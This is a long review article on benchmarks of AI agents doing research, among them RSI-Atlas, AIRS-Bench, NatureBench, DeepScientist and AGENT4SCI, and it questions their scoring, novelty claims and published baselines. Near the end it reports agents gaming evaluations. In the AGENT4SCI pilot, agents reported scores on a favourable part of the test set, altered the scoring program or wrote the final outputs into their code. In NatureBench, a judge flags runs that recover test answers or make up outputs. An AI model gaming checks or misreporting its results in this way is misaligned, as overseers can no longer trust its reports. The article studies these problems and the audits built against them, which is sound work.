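Something similar happened twice with GPT-6 Astra. In one task, it cut a density model's data generation time from 21.1 to 16.27 milliseconds, but its program ran even faster without the change it had proposed. In another, it cut the time from 2.7 seconds to 1.0 and predicted that Newton's method, a way of solving equations, would be faster than repeatedly halving an interval. Newton's method was not faster in the test that counted.

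These are 3 of the 12 improvements on the two chains where agents could run ablations. The agents reported the contradiction in all three cases. In a task about memory use, Opus 5's ablation supported its explanation, but Opus 5 misread the result.

Ablations supported some explanations too. Opus 5 sped up another density model by organising the 43 measurements into blocks, so that generating data took 16 sequential steps. Removing the blocks raised this to 172 steps and made generation take nearly 11 times as long.

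A wrong explanation doesn't lower the score, but it could waste the next round of research. An agent that read only Opus 5's result might spend its whole budget on better splines. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an AI system that designs policies for computer processors. Its researchers still had to work out by hand which parts of a policy produced the gain, and they expect such checks to remain a key bottleneck.

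Automating the checks requires a judge, and the one used in the pilot was a poor choice. On the graph tasks, 60 of the 100 points depended on yes-or-no questions about the agent's evidence, such as whether it had run an ablation. A separate copy of GPT-6 Astra answered these questions, although that model was also being tested. This doesn't affect the counts of improvements, which use only measured results. Xiao and colleagues recommend fixed rules where possible, and otherwise a model that isn't being tested.

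### Agents that took the reference's route

Six of the 24 improvements used the same approach as the task's reference. In four, the reference was the original method or a program the builders had prepared. In the other two, the agent arrived at the hidden later paper's method.

One was GPT-6 Astra's attempt at learning from 40 labelled images, which closely resembled FixMatch. In FixMatch, the model being trained guesses labels for unlabelled images, keeps a guess only if it is very confident, and learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy of the image. FixMatch reached 92.99% in the team's run, while GPT-6 Astra's version reached 34.23%. As in the speedrun, knowing roughly what to do was much easier than getting it to work, and here the agent couldn't run its code.

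The papers on the six chains date from 2017 to 2025, so both models' training data probably included these methods. Research mode allows this because it counts an improvement as valid whether the agent invented the method or remembered it. That makes sense for a loop that only needs better methods, but it means an improvement on one of these tasks isn't evidence of originality.

The other 18 improvements are not necessarily new either. Xiao and colleagues compared them with each task's own reference, but did not numerically measure how much they differed from human methods in general.

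### Published improvements that shrink or disappear

The pruning gap was much smaller in the pilot than in the published research. DSnoT repeatedly restores one removed weight and removes another in its place, to keep each layer's output close to the original. *Dynamic Sparse No Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, reported that it lowered perplexity from 10.69 to 10.22, a gain of 0.47. With the same language model, test text and share of weights removed, the gain in the pilot was 0.027, about 6% as large.

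Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of protocol, but an imperfect reproduction could also have caused it. The starting values are nearly identical, so the difference probably arises from DSnoT itself. The method is sensitive to the rules for choosing which weights to swap, with perplexity ranging from 10.22 to 11.24 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

A reproduction can easily pass an ordinary check and still lose almost all of the improvement. The team considered a compression method reproduced if its perplexity came within 5% of the published figure, and 10.678 is within 5% of 10.22.

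The amount of training can even reverse the ranking of two methods. In the results that Dolatabadi and colleagues collected, an older method called NAF beats their splines on MiniBooNE, 8.86 to 9.65 (lower is better). In the pilot, the splines beat NAF, 17.44 to 18.53. The test sets differ, so the scores aren't comparable across the two studies, and the published spline score is uncertain by about 0.5. But the published spline model trained for 200,000 steps, while every model in the pilot trained for only 1,000. At 1,000 steps, even the dense model used as the starting point for two other tasks scored 16.64, better than both. The agents' shares of about 2 in the capacity task therefore apply to very short training runs, and we don't know whether their methods would still beat NAF after full training.

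The published MiniBooNE scores also show that a builder can't assume each paper on a citation chain beats the previous one on the task's metric, as each speedrun record does. NAF came before the splines on the chain but has the better score. The later paper aimed instead for a model that is easy to run in reverse and still competitive.

Tuning can also account for a published improvement. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) retested GCN, a neural network from 2017, in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, the last paper on the pilot's graph chain. In one standard test, a model sorts 2,708 scientific papers by subject, using their words and citations. The usual published accuracy for GCN is 81.6%, against 82.1% for NAGphormer, a newer method on the same chain. Luo and colleagues got 85.1% from GCN after tuning settings such as the number of layers, but only 80.9% from NAGphormer when they retrained it.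 Tuned versions of older networks came first on 17 of 18 datasets.

Published comparisons can be unreliable across a whole field. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 69 studies that each proposed a method for data in which one category is rare. In 68 of them, the new method ranked best overall. But whenever a later study included an earlier winner, that winner ranked below the later study's own method. A task builder would find plenty of citations and stated limitations in such a field, but could not trust the size of the reported gains.

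As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose measuring both the starting point and the reference again under the task's own protocol before any agent runs. They didn't always manage this in the pilot. In the task with 40 labels, the FixMatch reference used seven times as many unlabelled images per step as the starting method, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. In one video task, the starting score of 64.58 was measured on every frame, while the agents' scores were measured on every second frame. Both agents scored about 60, but without a new measurement of the starting point, there is no way to tell whether they made it better or worse.

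## Matching the best machine-learning results, and by what method: AIRS-Bench and a study of imitation

AIRS-Bench, a benchmark led by researchers at Meta, gives the agent a problem and a dataset but, unlike RSI-Atlas, no starting method. The agent writes all the code itself and tries to match the best published result. Agents have matched it on some tasks, mostly with familiar techniques. Another group has examined how closely agents' methods resemble human ones.

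### Twenty tasks without starting code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks drawn from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task combines a dataset and a metric with a problem, such as answering questions about film plots, predicting the properties of molecules or forecasting demand for taxi apps. The team started from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and kept datasets with a recent best result. They checked each result against its paper, confirmed that the metric and test data matched, and replaced it if they found a better score. From about 100 tasks built this way, they chose 20 on which agents' average scores were within 0.02 of their averages on the full set.

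An agent has 24 hours and one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. It can read the scoring program, but it doesn't see the test answers, the state-of-the-art result or the method behind it. It may build on pretrained models, and the harness supplies 193 of them, mostly small ones from 2021 or earlier.

### A score based on the remaining error

Some of the tasks measure accuracy and others measure error, on very different scales. To combine them, Lupidi and colleagues use this formula:

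score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) ÷ (φ(SOTA) − φ(worst))

where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible result|

"Worst" is the lowest result that any tested agent obtained on the task. The function φ rises by 1 each time the distance to a perfect result shrinks tenfold, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999.

Suppose the metric is accuracy, with a best possible result of 1. The worst agent scored 0.50, the SOTA is 0.90 and a new agent reaches 0.95. Their distances from a perfect result are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, so:

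- φ(worst) = −log₁₀ 0.50 = 0.301
- φ(SOTA) = −log₁₀ 0.10 = 1.000
- φ(agent) = −log₁₀ 0.05 = 1.301

The agent's score is (1.301 − 0.301) ÷ (1.000 − 0.301) = 1.000 ÷ 0.699 = 1.43. A linear score would be (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.125.

An agent with an accuracy of 0.80 would get a linear score of 0.75, but only 0.57 with the logarithm. The transform always gives less credit than the linear score for getting part of the way to the SOTA and more for going past it, and a perfect result would get an infinite score. This makes sense if the last errors are the hardest to remove, but less so if some of the test answers are wrong, because then the last errors may be impossible to remove honestly.

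The choice of scale also affects which tasks look hard. On a task about forecasting visits to Wikipedia pages, agents averaged 0.07 on the logarithmic scale, where it ranked as the 16th easiest task, and 0.37 on the linear scale, where it ranked 9th. A linear score gives a lot of credit for avoiding a disastrous forecast, even if the result is still far from the SOTA.

The score resembles the share of the gap closed, but its scale starts at the worst agent's result instead of an earlier human method's. If a new agent got an accuracy of 0.10, the score of the agent with an accuracy of 0.80 would rise from 0.57 to 0.68, even though that agent hadn't improved. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that an agent has made 68% of the progress that human researchers made.

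### Four results above the state of the art

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents built from six models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, and different ways of searching for a solution. The best agent's average score was 0.40. More than 40% of all runs ended without a valid submission and counted as zero.

At least one run beat the SOTA on four of the 20 tasks, and no run matched it on the other 16. Each agent attempted each task at least ten times, so each of the four successes is the best of at least 140 attempts at that task.

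| Task | SOTA and its method | Best agent result and its method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SICK) | 90.5%: one fine-tuned language model | 93.1%: two fine-tuned models, with a simple model to combine their outputs |
| How similar two sentences are (SICK) | 0.85: one fine-tuned model with a new training objective | 0.89: weighted average of three models |
| Which of two options fits a sentence (WinoGrande) | 85%: a fine-tuned model, published in 2020 | 88%: a fine-tuned model from 2021 |
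| Demand and prices for taxi apps (error, lower is better) | 1.185: a general forecasting model | 1.153: a small network trained on this dataset |

Lupidi and colleagues call the first of these agent methods original. It differs from the paper's method, but combining models in this way is standard practice in Kaggle competitions. The harness's instructions, which described the agent as a "Kaggle grandmaster", may have encouraged this approach.

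The human results were also easier to beat than the term "SOTA" suggests. The best published score on a dataset is sometimes just the highest one that somebody happened to report. On WinoGrande, the agent used a pretrained model that didn't exist when the reference paper came out. On the taxi task, the reference model had never been trained on the dataset. The 90.5% on SICK comes from a paper mainly about problems with the dataset, so there was little reason to try for another two points.

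### Newer agents on AIRS-Bench

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher scores in August. Its agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and averaged 0.684.

They then tried to improve how the agent chose its experiments, since it could propose far more than it could run in 24 hours. At each step the agent proposed 15 programs, and a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to decide which one to run. This raised the average to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the language model could first spend five minutes on small trial experiments. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. The evidence for a higher final score is weaker. A run with either version beat a run of the original agent about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

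Foster and colleagues also estimated what perfect choices would achieve, by running all 15 programs at each step and counting only the best one as a run by the agent. The average score was 0.748, or 0.759 when they used the hidden test answers to choose. Choosing better among its own proposals would therefore raise this agent's score only slightly. To reach 1, it would probably need better proposals or a different way of searching.

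The agents set new records on two tasks. On WinoGrande, one agent reached 94.1%, above the previous best agent score of 90.4%. It fine-tuned a Qwen model from 2024 and averaged the model's predictions over different orders of the answer options. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, another reached 95.7%, above the human SOTA of 94.2%. It wrote a prompt with worked examples, had a small Qwen model answer each question ten times, and took the most common answer.

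Both methods are familiar, and the SVAMP result may owe more to better pretrained models than to better research. SVAMP was one of the three hardest tasks for the earlier agents, which averaged 0.01 on it, and few of the models supplied to them would have been good at arithmetic. The human SOTA was set with GPT-4, a 2023 model, using a special prompt. The test has only 300 questions, so the new record beats the old one by four or five correct answers, which could easily be luck.

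### Seventy-two attempts at six human leaderboards

Looking at winning methods one by one gives an impression of how familiar they are, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that familiarity in *When AI Designs AI*. They chose six tasks and collected 327 entries from the human literature on them, with papers and available code.

Six agents attempted each of the six tasks both with and without a folder containing the human papers and code, which makes 72 configurations. Without the folder, an agent could still use the internet if its harness allowed it. Three of the agents were Claude Code with different models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2). The others were Codex with GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and MLEvolve, a research system that also used GPT-5.5. Each configuration had up to 24 hours on one older graphics processor and could submit up to ten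 solutions.

| Task | Human SOTA | Best agent result | Configurations that reached the SOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 93.1% | 93.6% | 1 of 12 |
| Emotions in online comments (F1) | 0.552 | 0.564 | 8 of 12 |
| Subjects of papers in a citation network (accuracy) | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Links in a protein network (share found) | 76.6% | 64.9% | 0 of 12 |
| Electrical transformer readings (error) | 0.375 | 0.505 | 0 of 12 |
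| Weather (error) | 0.217 | 0.207 | 1 of 12 |

Of the 72 configurations, 10 reached or passed the human SOTA, eight of them on one task. Even these results may slightly overstate the agents' performance, because the agent learned its score after each submission and the table shows the best of up to ten. Some of the narrow wins could therefore be lucky submissions. On the other hand, a day on one old processor is not much computing for some of these tasks, and more might have narrowed the larger gaps.

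The folder of human papers made little difference, probably because the agents hardly used it. Agents did better with the folder in 20 of the 36 comparisons, worse in 15 and the same in one. Five of the ten successes came with the folder and five without. The agents opened only 5.4% of the papers and code, and in 28 of 36 configurations they never looked at any of the top three human methods. Agents with internet access searched for existing methods in only 2 of 60 configurations. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering agents the literature, and we don't know what would happen if they read it. The folder might help on some tasks, since five of the six agents did better with it on the citation network, by about two to four percentage points.

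### Measuring how far a method is from human ones

To compare methods, Yang and colleagues divided each task into modules, the parts a solution needs, such as data preparation and network type. They listed the options that human methods had used for each module. Language models drafted these lists from the papers' code, and human experts corrected them. They then described each method as a list of choices, one per module.

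The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ. An agent's distance from the human record is its distance from the nearest human method:

distance(agent, humans) = the smallest distance(agent, h) over all collected human methods h

For example, take two human birdsong recognisers and one that an agent designed:

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
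|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the sound | Spectrogram | Raw waveform | Spectrogram |
| Noise added in training | Rain and wind | None | Rain and wind |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer | Transformer |
| Final prediction | One model | Average of five | Average of five |

The agent's method differs from A in the last two modules and from B in the first two, so its distance is 2, even though people had already used every part of it. If the agent had copied A and changed only the learning rate, the distance would be 0, because the measure ignores settings and small differences in code.

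Of the solutions the agents submitted, 45.3% had a distance of 0 and 28.4% had a distance of 1. Only 3.2% didn't fit the modules. Of the individual choices, 95.3% were options that a human method had already used. The agents also often repeated designs. Each configuration could submit ten solutions, but the median number of different designs was 3.5.

Unusual designs generally didn't do better. The 23 solutions that didn't fit the modules all ranked outside the top quarter for their tasks. MLEvolve's solutions differed most from human methods, with more than half at a distance of 3 or more, and it had the worst average rank of the six agents. But the best weather-forecasting solution, which beat the human SOTA, also had a distance of 3.

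All ten successful configurations got their best result with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The winning agents on both SICK tasks in AIRS-Bench also used ensembles. An ensemble is one of the most reliable ways to gain a point or two of accuracy. Researchers often avoid ensembles because they want to show that one new idea works, but an agent judged only by its score doesn't have that reason to avoid them.

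### Does distance measure novelty?

Yang and colleagues write that they don't evaluate novelty, and their measure would be a poor substitute for it. It counts every module equally, so a small change can count as much as a brilliant one. The optimizer Muon proved useful well beyond the NanoGPT speedrun, but it would probably have had a distance of only 1 because it replaced one part of the training program. A pointless mixture of four old techniques could have a distance of 3.

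Their headline figure, that 96.8% of agents' methods fall within "human-derived algorithmic design spaces", is also weaker than it sounds. When an agent used a new option for an existing module, the researchers added the option to the list and counted the method as inside the space. A method could therefore contain a real invention and still be among the 96.8%. It is more informative that 4.7% of choices had not appeared in any human method. In the best methods of the ten successful configurations, that share was 12%. Most of those successes were on the emotion task, so the higher share may reflect that task more than what makes a method succeed, but it doesn't fit with pure imitation.

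The study also lacks a human comparison. Most papers by people borrow most of their method too. If a typical new paper differs from its nearest predecessor in one module, agents stay about as close to earlier work as people do. Yang and colleagues could test this by measuring the distance between each paper they already have and earlier ones.

The measure is good at detecting a lack of novelty. A distance of 0 means that people had already published the agent's design, apart from settings and details, and nearly half the solutions scored 0. Similarly, some agents in RSI-Atlas used the same approach as the reference, and agents in NatureBench mostly applied familiar methods to problems in natural science.

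### Two weeks of machine time and three years of human research

The claims for DeepScientist, a system from Westlake University in China, are much stronger. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that its progress over two weeks on detecting AI-written text was "comparable to three years of human research". In the ICLR 2026 conference version, Weng and colleagues (2026) add that the system redesigned core methods, "not merely recombining existing techniques".

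DeepScientist stores human-written papers and its own results in a memory. A language model proposes ideas and rates each from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and how much there is to learn from trying it. The system tests the idea with the highest weighted sum of these ratings. If the idea beats the existing method, other agents run further experiments and write a paper, and the result goes into the memory for the next round. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and three human experts checked its results.

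The measure for text detection was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-written text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best human-designed method of its type scored 0.800 on the RAID dataset. DeepScientist produced three successively better detectors, and the last scored 0.863 and took about half as long per text.

The comparison with human research comes from a graph with two panels. One shows the scores of human methods by year of publication, and the other shows the scores of DeepScientist's methods by day. To turn an improvement into years, one divides it by the human rate of progress:

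years of progress = agent's improvement ÷ human improvement per year

Converting an agent's gain into years of human progress gives different answers depending on which years one counts, unless progress is steady, which it rarely is in a field with a handful of important papers. Suppose the best birdsong recogniser was right 52% of the time in 2020, 53% in 2023 and 60% in 2024, and an agent then raises this to 66%. People gained 8 points in four years, or 2 a year, so the agent's 6 points equal three years of progress. At the last year's rate of 7 points, they equal about ten months.

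The conversion also assumes that researchers spent those years trying to raise their scores on RAID, but RAID came out in August 2024, after three of the four papers that Weng and colleagues cite for the three years. The fourth had a different aim, making existing detectors work with proprietary models. DeepScientist could aim at RAID from the start. Running the older methods on RAID, all with the same underlying language model, makes the scores comparable but not the effort behind them.

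The budgets also differed. For text detection, DeepScientist generated 2,472 ideas and tested 600, and seven of those improved on the existing method. Across its three tasks, it generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and made progress with 21, using more than 20,000 hours of processor time. Its two servers had a total of 16 graphics processors. If all 16 ran text detection for the two weeks, they used 5,376 processor-hours, equivalent to more than seven months on one processor.

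The calendar time therefore depends heavily on the hardware. In a separate week-long experiment, DeepScientist found no improvements with one or two processors, one improvement with four, and 11 with 16. There are no comparable figures for the human methods.

DeepScientist also started with working code for a strong detector and the papers that explained it, both of which came from the three years of human research. A fairer test would give a few specialists the same papers, code, dataset and processors, and see how far they got in two weeks.

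The amount of work in a year of research can also vary widely, since five people may have worked on a problem in one year and five hundred in another. METR avoids this difficulty by estimating the labour behind the NanoGPT speedrun records instead of using the dates of the results.

Finally, the graph leaves out commercial detectors, whose makers publish less about their methods. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, three of these detectors caught plain AI-written text almost perfectly but missed up to one in five texts in which the AI imitated a particular author. Those results can't go on the graph because they aren't for RAID and came later, but they suggest that published methods don't show everything people had achieved.

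DeepScientist seems to have improved a published method substantially on one dataset. The figure of three years adds little to that, and Weng and colleagues don't give such a figure for their other two tasks. On one of these, speeding up a language model's output, 312 tests led to a 1.9% improvement.

### Were DeepScientist's methods new?

The evidence that DeepScientist found something new is stronger than the evidence for the three-year claim. Its last two detectors treat a text as a signal, like a sound recording, and use signal-processing techniques to find places where the text's statistics suddenly change. The techniques are old, but the earlier detectors in the comparison average over the whole text instead of looking for such changes. Three researchers who had reviewed for ICLR assessed the system's five papers and praised the novelty of all five.

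They were less impressed by the experiments, citing too few tests on standard benchmarks, missing comparisons with essential earlier methods, and too few ablations. The paper on the final detector, which scored 0.863, averaged only 1.67 out of 4 for soundness. The five papers' overall scores averaged 5.00 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for all ICLR 2025 submissions, but a 5 meant "borderline reject".

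Experts examined 300 of the system's failed tests and found that about 60% had stopped early because of errors in the code. Most of the rest ran properly but brought no improvement. Choosing which ideas to test also mattered a lot. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, almost none succeeded.

A newer system, *ScientistTwo* (2026), takes two to three days to complete a research cycle and has also improved on its own earlier results. Nine experienced reviewers read 33 of its papers and rated them about equal to human papers overall, better on experiments and very slightly worse on methods. This comparison avoids some of the problems with publication dates because the reviewers judge the quality of the finished papers.

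A comparison of speed can mislead if it ignores quality. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a test of an early system that writes research papers, found that each manuscript took about 3.5 hours of human effort and concluded that the system worked 3 to 11 times as fast as a human researcher. But the manuscripts were of fairly low quality, so the system may have saved time that a good researcher would not have spent on them.

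## NatureBench: published results from the natural sciences

AIRS-Bench and RSI-Atlas test agents on machine-learning research. In *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents have to match published results in the natural sciences, for example in predicting the products of a chemical reaction or identifying genes involved in cancer. The 90 tasks come from papers published in the Nature family of journals between 2022 and 2025. As in AIRS-Bench, the agent gets a problem and data but no starting method.

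### From 5,500 papers to 90 tasks

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collected from ten journals | about 5,500 |
| Research articles, without news and editorials | about 2,500 |
| Passed the three filters | about 200 |
| Data downloaded and checked | about 180 |
| Task built | about 160 |
| Survived trial runs by agents | 90 |

Language models did most of the filtering, and people confirmed the most important corrections. A paper had to meet three conditions:

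- It contains a task that the builders can extract. The main contribution has to be a machine-learning method, or a scientific problem stated in machine-learning terms.
- A program can score the task. The paper has to claim the best result on some measure of quality, and the scoring can't depend on human judgment, an outside service or part of the paper's own method.
- The data are complete and public. Anyone can download them without applying for access, they match the version used in the paper, and they take up no more than 50 gigabytes.

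These conditions exclude most of what natural scientists do. The first excludes laboratory experiments, pure theory, new instruments, and studies that use machine learning only as a tool for some other purpose. The second excludes methods that are only faster, cheaper or easier to interpret, and any result that experts have to judge. The third would exclude patient records that researchers must apply to see. Three journals, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and *Nature Computational Science*, supply 78 of the 90 tasks, and four of the original ten journals supply none. NatureBench therefore tests whether agents can build machine-learning models for scientific data, which is a small part of natural science.

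The builders also had to hide each paper's method, which the files can reveal. If the imaginary birdsong team had released its recordings along with a folder of copies with added rain, any agent that opened the folder would know what to try. The builders therefore kept a file only if it helps define the task regardless of the method used. In the birdsong example, they would keep the original recordings and the species labels but remove the rainy copies and the trained model. The instructions to the agent don't identify the paper either.

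The agent can't see the test answers, the scoring program or the published result, which are on a separate service. But it can submit predictions to this service any number of times, and each time it gets back its exact score and its distance from the published result. It can therefore overfit to the test, as contestants did to Kaggle's public leaderboards, and it can calculate the published result from the two numbers.

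Each task went through 36 automatic checks. In one, the builders submitted the correct answers to confirm that these scored nearly perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted every task, which exposed further faults, such as inputs that leaked the answer and targets that a simple formula could compute exactly. Finally, the builders gave two agents the source papers and told them to follow the published methods. After this audit, the builders dropped 45 tasks for reasons such as missing data or distorted scoring, and made small repairs to 17.

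When following the paper, Opus 4.6 beat the published result or came within 5% of it on 30 of the final 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Where both succeeded, their results were very close to the published ones, which suggests that the scoring is accurate. On 55 tasks, neither agent got within 5%. Wang, Cheng and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents' limited ability and computing budget. They may be right, but NatureBench, unlike PaperBenchX, has no working version of each experiment by a human expert to confirm that the published result can be reached.

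Both agents did better without the paper, reaching the same standard on 41 and 29 tasks. The published methods often needed heavier training and more complicated software, and an agent without the paper could choose a method that fitted into four hours.

### The relative gap

The tasks use 81 different primary metrics. To compare them, the builders convert each result into a relative gap, g:

g = d × (agent's result − published result) ÷ |published result|

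Here d is 1 if a higher result is better and −1 if a lower one is. Most tasks have several test datasets, and the task's score is the average of g over them. A dataset without a valid submission gets −1. An agent matches the SOTA if g is at least 0, but the benchmark counts it as surpassing the SOTA only if g is greater than 0.1.

Suppose the published birdsong recogniser is right 70% of the time and the agent's is right 74% of the time. Higher accuracy is better, so g = (74 − 70) ÷ 70 = 0.057, which counts as a match. If the same results are scored by error rate instead, the figures are 30% and 26%. Lower error is better, so g = −1 × (26 − 30) ÷ 30 = 0.133, which counts as surpassing the SOTA.

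Unlike the share of the gap closed, g does not depend on how well earlier methods performed. An agent with 74% accuracy gets the same g whether the published method raised accuracy from 69% to 70% or from 40% to 70%.

On some tasks, surpassing the SOTA is practically impossible. In the task on chemical reactions, the published method predicts the right product 90.8% of the time, and an agent would need an accuracy above 99.88% to count as surpassing it. If the published accuracy were 91%, even a perfect agent would fall short of the threshold. The highest possible surpass rate is therefore probably well below 100%.

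The score g has no lower limit. If the published error is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.11, g is −10, whereas submitting nothing scores −1. A few results like this pulled every agent's average far below zero, so Wang, Cheng and colleagues rely mainly on how often an agent matches or beats the SOTA.

### The results of June 2026

Twelve agents, each a different model in one of three harnesses, attempted every task once. They had four hours, a single graphics processor on all but three tasks, and no web search. The table shows the top five and the weakest.

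| Model | Surpassed the SOTA (g > 0.1) | Matched or surpassed it (g ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 90 (17.8%) | 43 of 90 (47.8%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 (15.6%) | 37 (41.1%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 (15.6%) | 34 (37.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 (14.4%) | 40 (44.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 (12.2%) | 33 (36.7%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1 (1.1%) | 12 (13.3%) |

Each agent made one attempt per task, so the differences among the top four could be luck. Many failures were narrow. Opus 4.7's median g was −0.007, less than 1% short of the published result.

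Results varied a lot by field. Opus 4.7 matched the SOTA on 17 of 31 tasks about cells but only 3 of 14 biomedical tasks, and the other agents did better and worse in roughly the same fields. Agents also did slightly worse on the 15 tasks that combine several fields, matching the SOTA in 28% of runs versus 33% on the rest.

### Turning science into supervised prediction

To find out how agents succeeded, Wang, Cheng and colleagues compared their methods with the papers' methods in 900 runs, which cover ten of the twelve agents. In 32.2% of these runs the agent matched or surpassed the SOTA. They attributed those successes to the following:

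| Main source of success | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| Recasting the task as supervised prediction | 45.5% |
| Optimisation and tuning | 17.6% |
| An engineering pipeline | 11.0% |
| A method like the paper's | 9.0% |
| Pretrained or larger models | 8.6% |
| A different method based on scientific reasoning | 8.3% |

In supervised prediction, a model trains on examples with known answers and then predicts the answers for new ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues call converting a scientific problem into this form "methodological translation".

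GPT-5.5's attempt at a genomics task is a good illustration, although it fell short of the SOTA. The task has 19 parts, such as recognising the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. The published method first trains a large model on a large amount of DNA to learn general patterns, then adapts it to each part. GPT-5.5 instead trained models from scratch on the labelled examples. It began by counting short DNA fragments, which gave a g of −0.41. It then added neural networks and special rules for some parts, and reached −0.14 on the 220th of its 258 submissions. But its models never learned the general patterns that the published model learned in its first stage of training.

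Wang, Cheng and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the method. They attribute 45.1% of all failures to a wrong choice of method and 24.4% to too little time or computing power. These two causes are hard to separate here, because an agent could hardly train a large DNA model in four hours on one processor.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro more clearly ran out of time on the chemical-reaction task. It chose a reasonable type of model, but training it used up much of the budget. Its first valid submission got 13.7% of the products right. The agent then had the model consider several candidates when generating answers, instead of committing to the most likely next symbol at each step. Accuracy rose to 58.5%, still far below the published 90.8%. Only 3.1% of failures came from misunderstanding the task.

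Agents matched the SOTA in 37.7% of runs when they used a method from the same broad family as the original paper's, compared with 29.6% when they used one from another family. In one task, Opus 4.7 had to identify cancer genes from eight networks of interacting genes or proteins. Like the original researchers, it used a neural network designed for graphs. It then averaged many versions of the model and reached a g of 0.177 after six submissions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues call this a genuine success but note that the agent didn't propose a new method.

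NatureBench concludes that agents mostly succeed through generic engineering instead of scientific invention. This is probably true, but its selection of papers made this result likely. Every paper had to contain a machine-learning task, and most of the tasks are classification or numerical prediction, for which supervised prediction is an obvious choice. Most of the source papers also adapt an established method to a new scientific setting. Like *When AI Designs AI*, NatureBench doesn't apply its own classification to the human methods.

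### Invalid shortcuts and contamination

After each run, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks for invalid shortcuts, such as making up outputs, recovering the test answers, exploiting the scoring service's feedback, and skipping model training. The judge also looks for fixed rules used in place of learning. Treating these as invalid is the most debatable criterion, since a simple rule that predicts as well as a trained model might be a discovery.

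If the judge flags a run, the agent gets no score for the task. GPT-5.5 lost 13 tasks this way, the most of any agent, while the two Claude Opus models lost none. Wang, Cheng and colleagues also reviewed the tasks most open to abuse and found that nearly all of the frequent submissions were legitimate attempts to improve. However, the judge wouldn't flag an agent that overfitted by keeping the best of 258 submissions.

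The protection against contamination is weaker. The builders used recent papers, removed traces of the methods from the files and disabled web search. But all the papers came out in 2025 or earlier and all the data are public, so the strongest models had probably trained on many of them. InnovationEval tests for this by comparing models with different knowledge cutoffs, which NatureBench doesn't do.

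Some evidence suggests that remembering the papers' methods wasn't decisive. The success rates for same-family and other-family methods imply that agents used a different kind of method from the paper's in about two thirds of runs. If they had been recalling the papers, they would probably have followed the published approach more often. A model could still have remembered some of the test data.

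### Newer results on parts of the benchmark

The models in the June table are no longer the strongest, and the later results cover only some of the tasks. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses NatureBench Lite, a selection of ten tasks that favours moderately tractable ones. In October, *MLExpert* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had surpassed the SOTA on five of these ten tasks and matched it on four others. MLExpert, a model trained for machine-learning engineering, surpassed the SOTA on five and matched it on two others. The model its developers started from had matched the SOTA on four and surpassed it on none.

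These figures are not comparable with the 17.8% on the full benchmark. The tasks are easier, each one counts for ten percentage points of the score, and MLExpert ran only once, on faster processors. But MLExpert's improvement over the original model fits the view that many of these tasks mainly require skill in machine-learning engineering.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, used 40 of the tasks to compare harnesses, giving each the same model and the same amount of time. One harness was a single coding session with a few simple tools. The others were more elaborate open-source systems that organise the search or coordinate several agents. The single session did at least as well in every comparison on NatureBench. Better results on these tasks are therefore more likely to come from better models than from more elaborate harnesses.

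### AGENT4SCI: starting from the best published method

An agent in NatureBench has to come up with a whole method, but in *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published method and told them to improve it. The 25 tasks in their testbed, AGENT4SCI, come from 20 scientific benchmarks and include forecasting the carbon stored in forests and removing noise from a search for dark matter. The agent gets the paper, working code, training data, eight powerful graphics processors and 12 hours.

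In a 12-task pilot, the agents worked directly with the original researchers' files and gamed the evaluation on five tasks. Some reported their score on only a favourable part of the test set. Others altered the scoring program or wrote the final outputs into their code.

Zhong and colleagues then made cheating much harder. They rebuilt each published method, kept the test data in a separate environment, and had a second agent score the finished model there. A third agent audited the runs and flagged none of the main ones. Auditors based on models from three companies agreed on all 40 runs they rechecked, and each caught all five cases of gaming from the pilot. These results are somewhat reassuring about NatureBench too, where a Claude model judged other Claude models.

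On average, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published methods by 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. At least one agent made progress on every benchmark. Two large gains account for more than half of Opus 4.6's average, and its median improvement was 5.6%.

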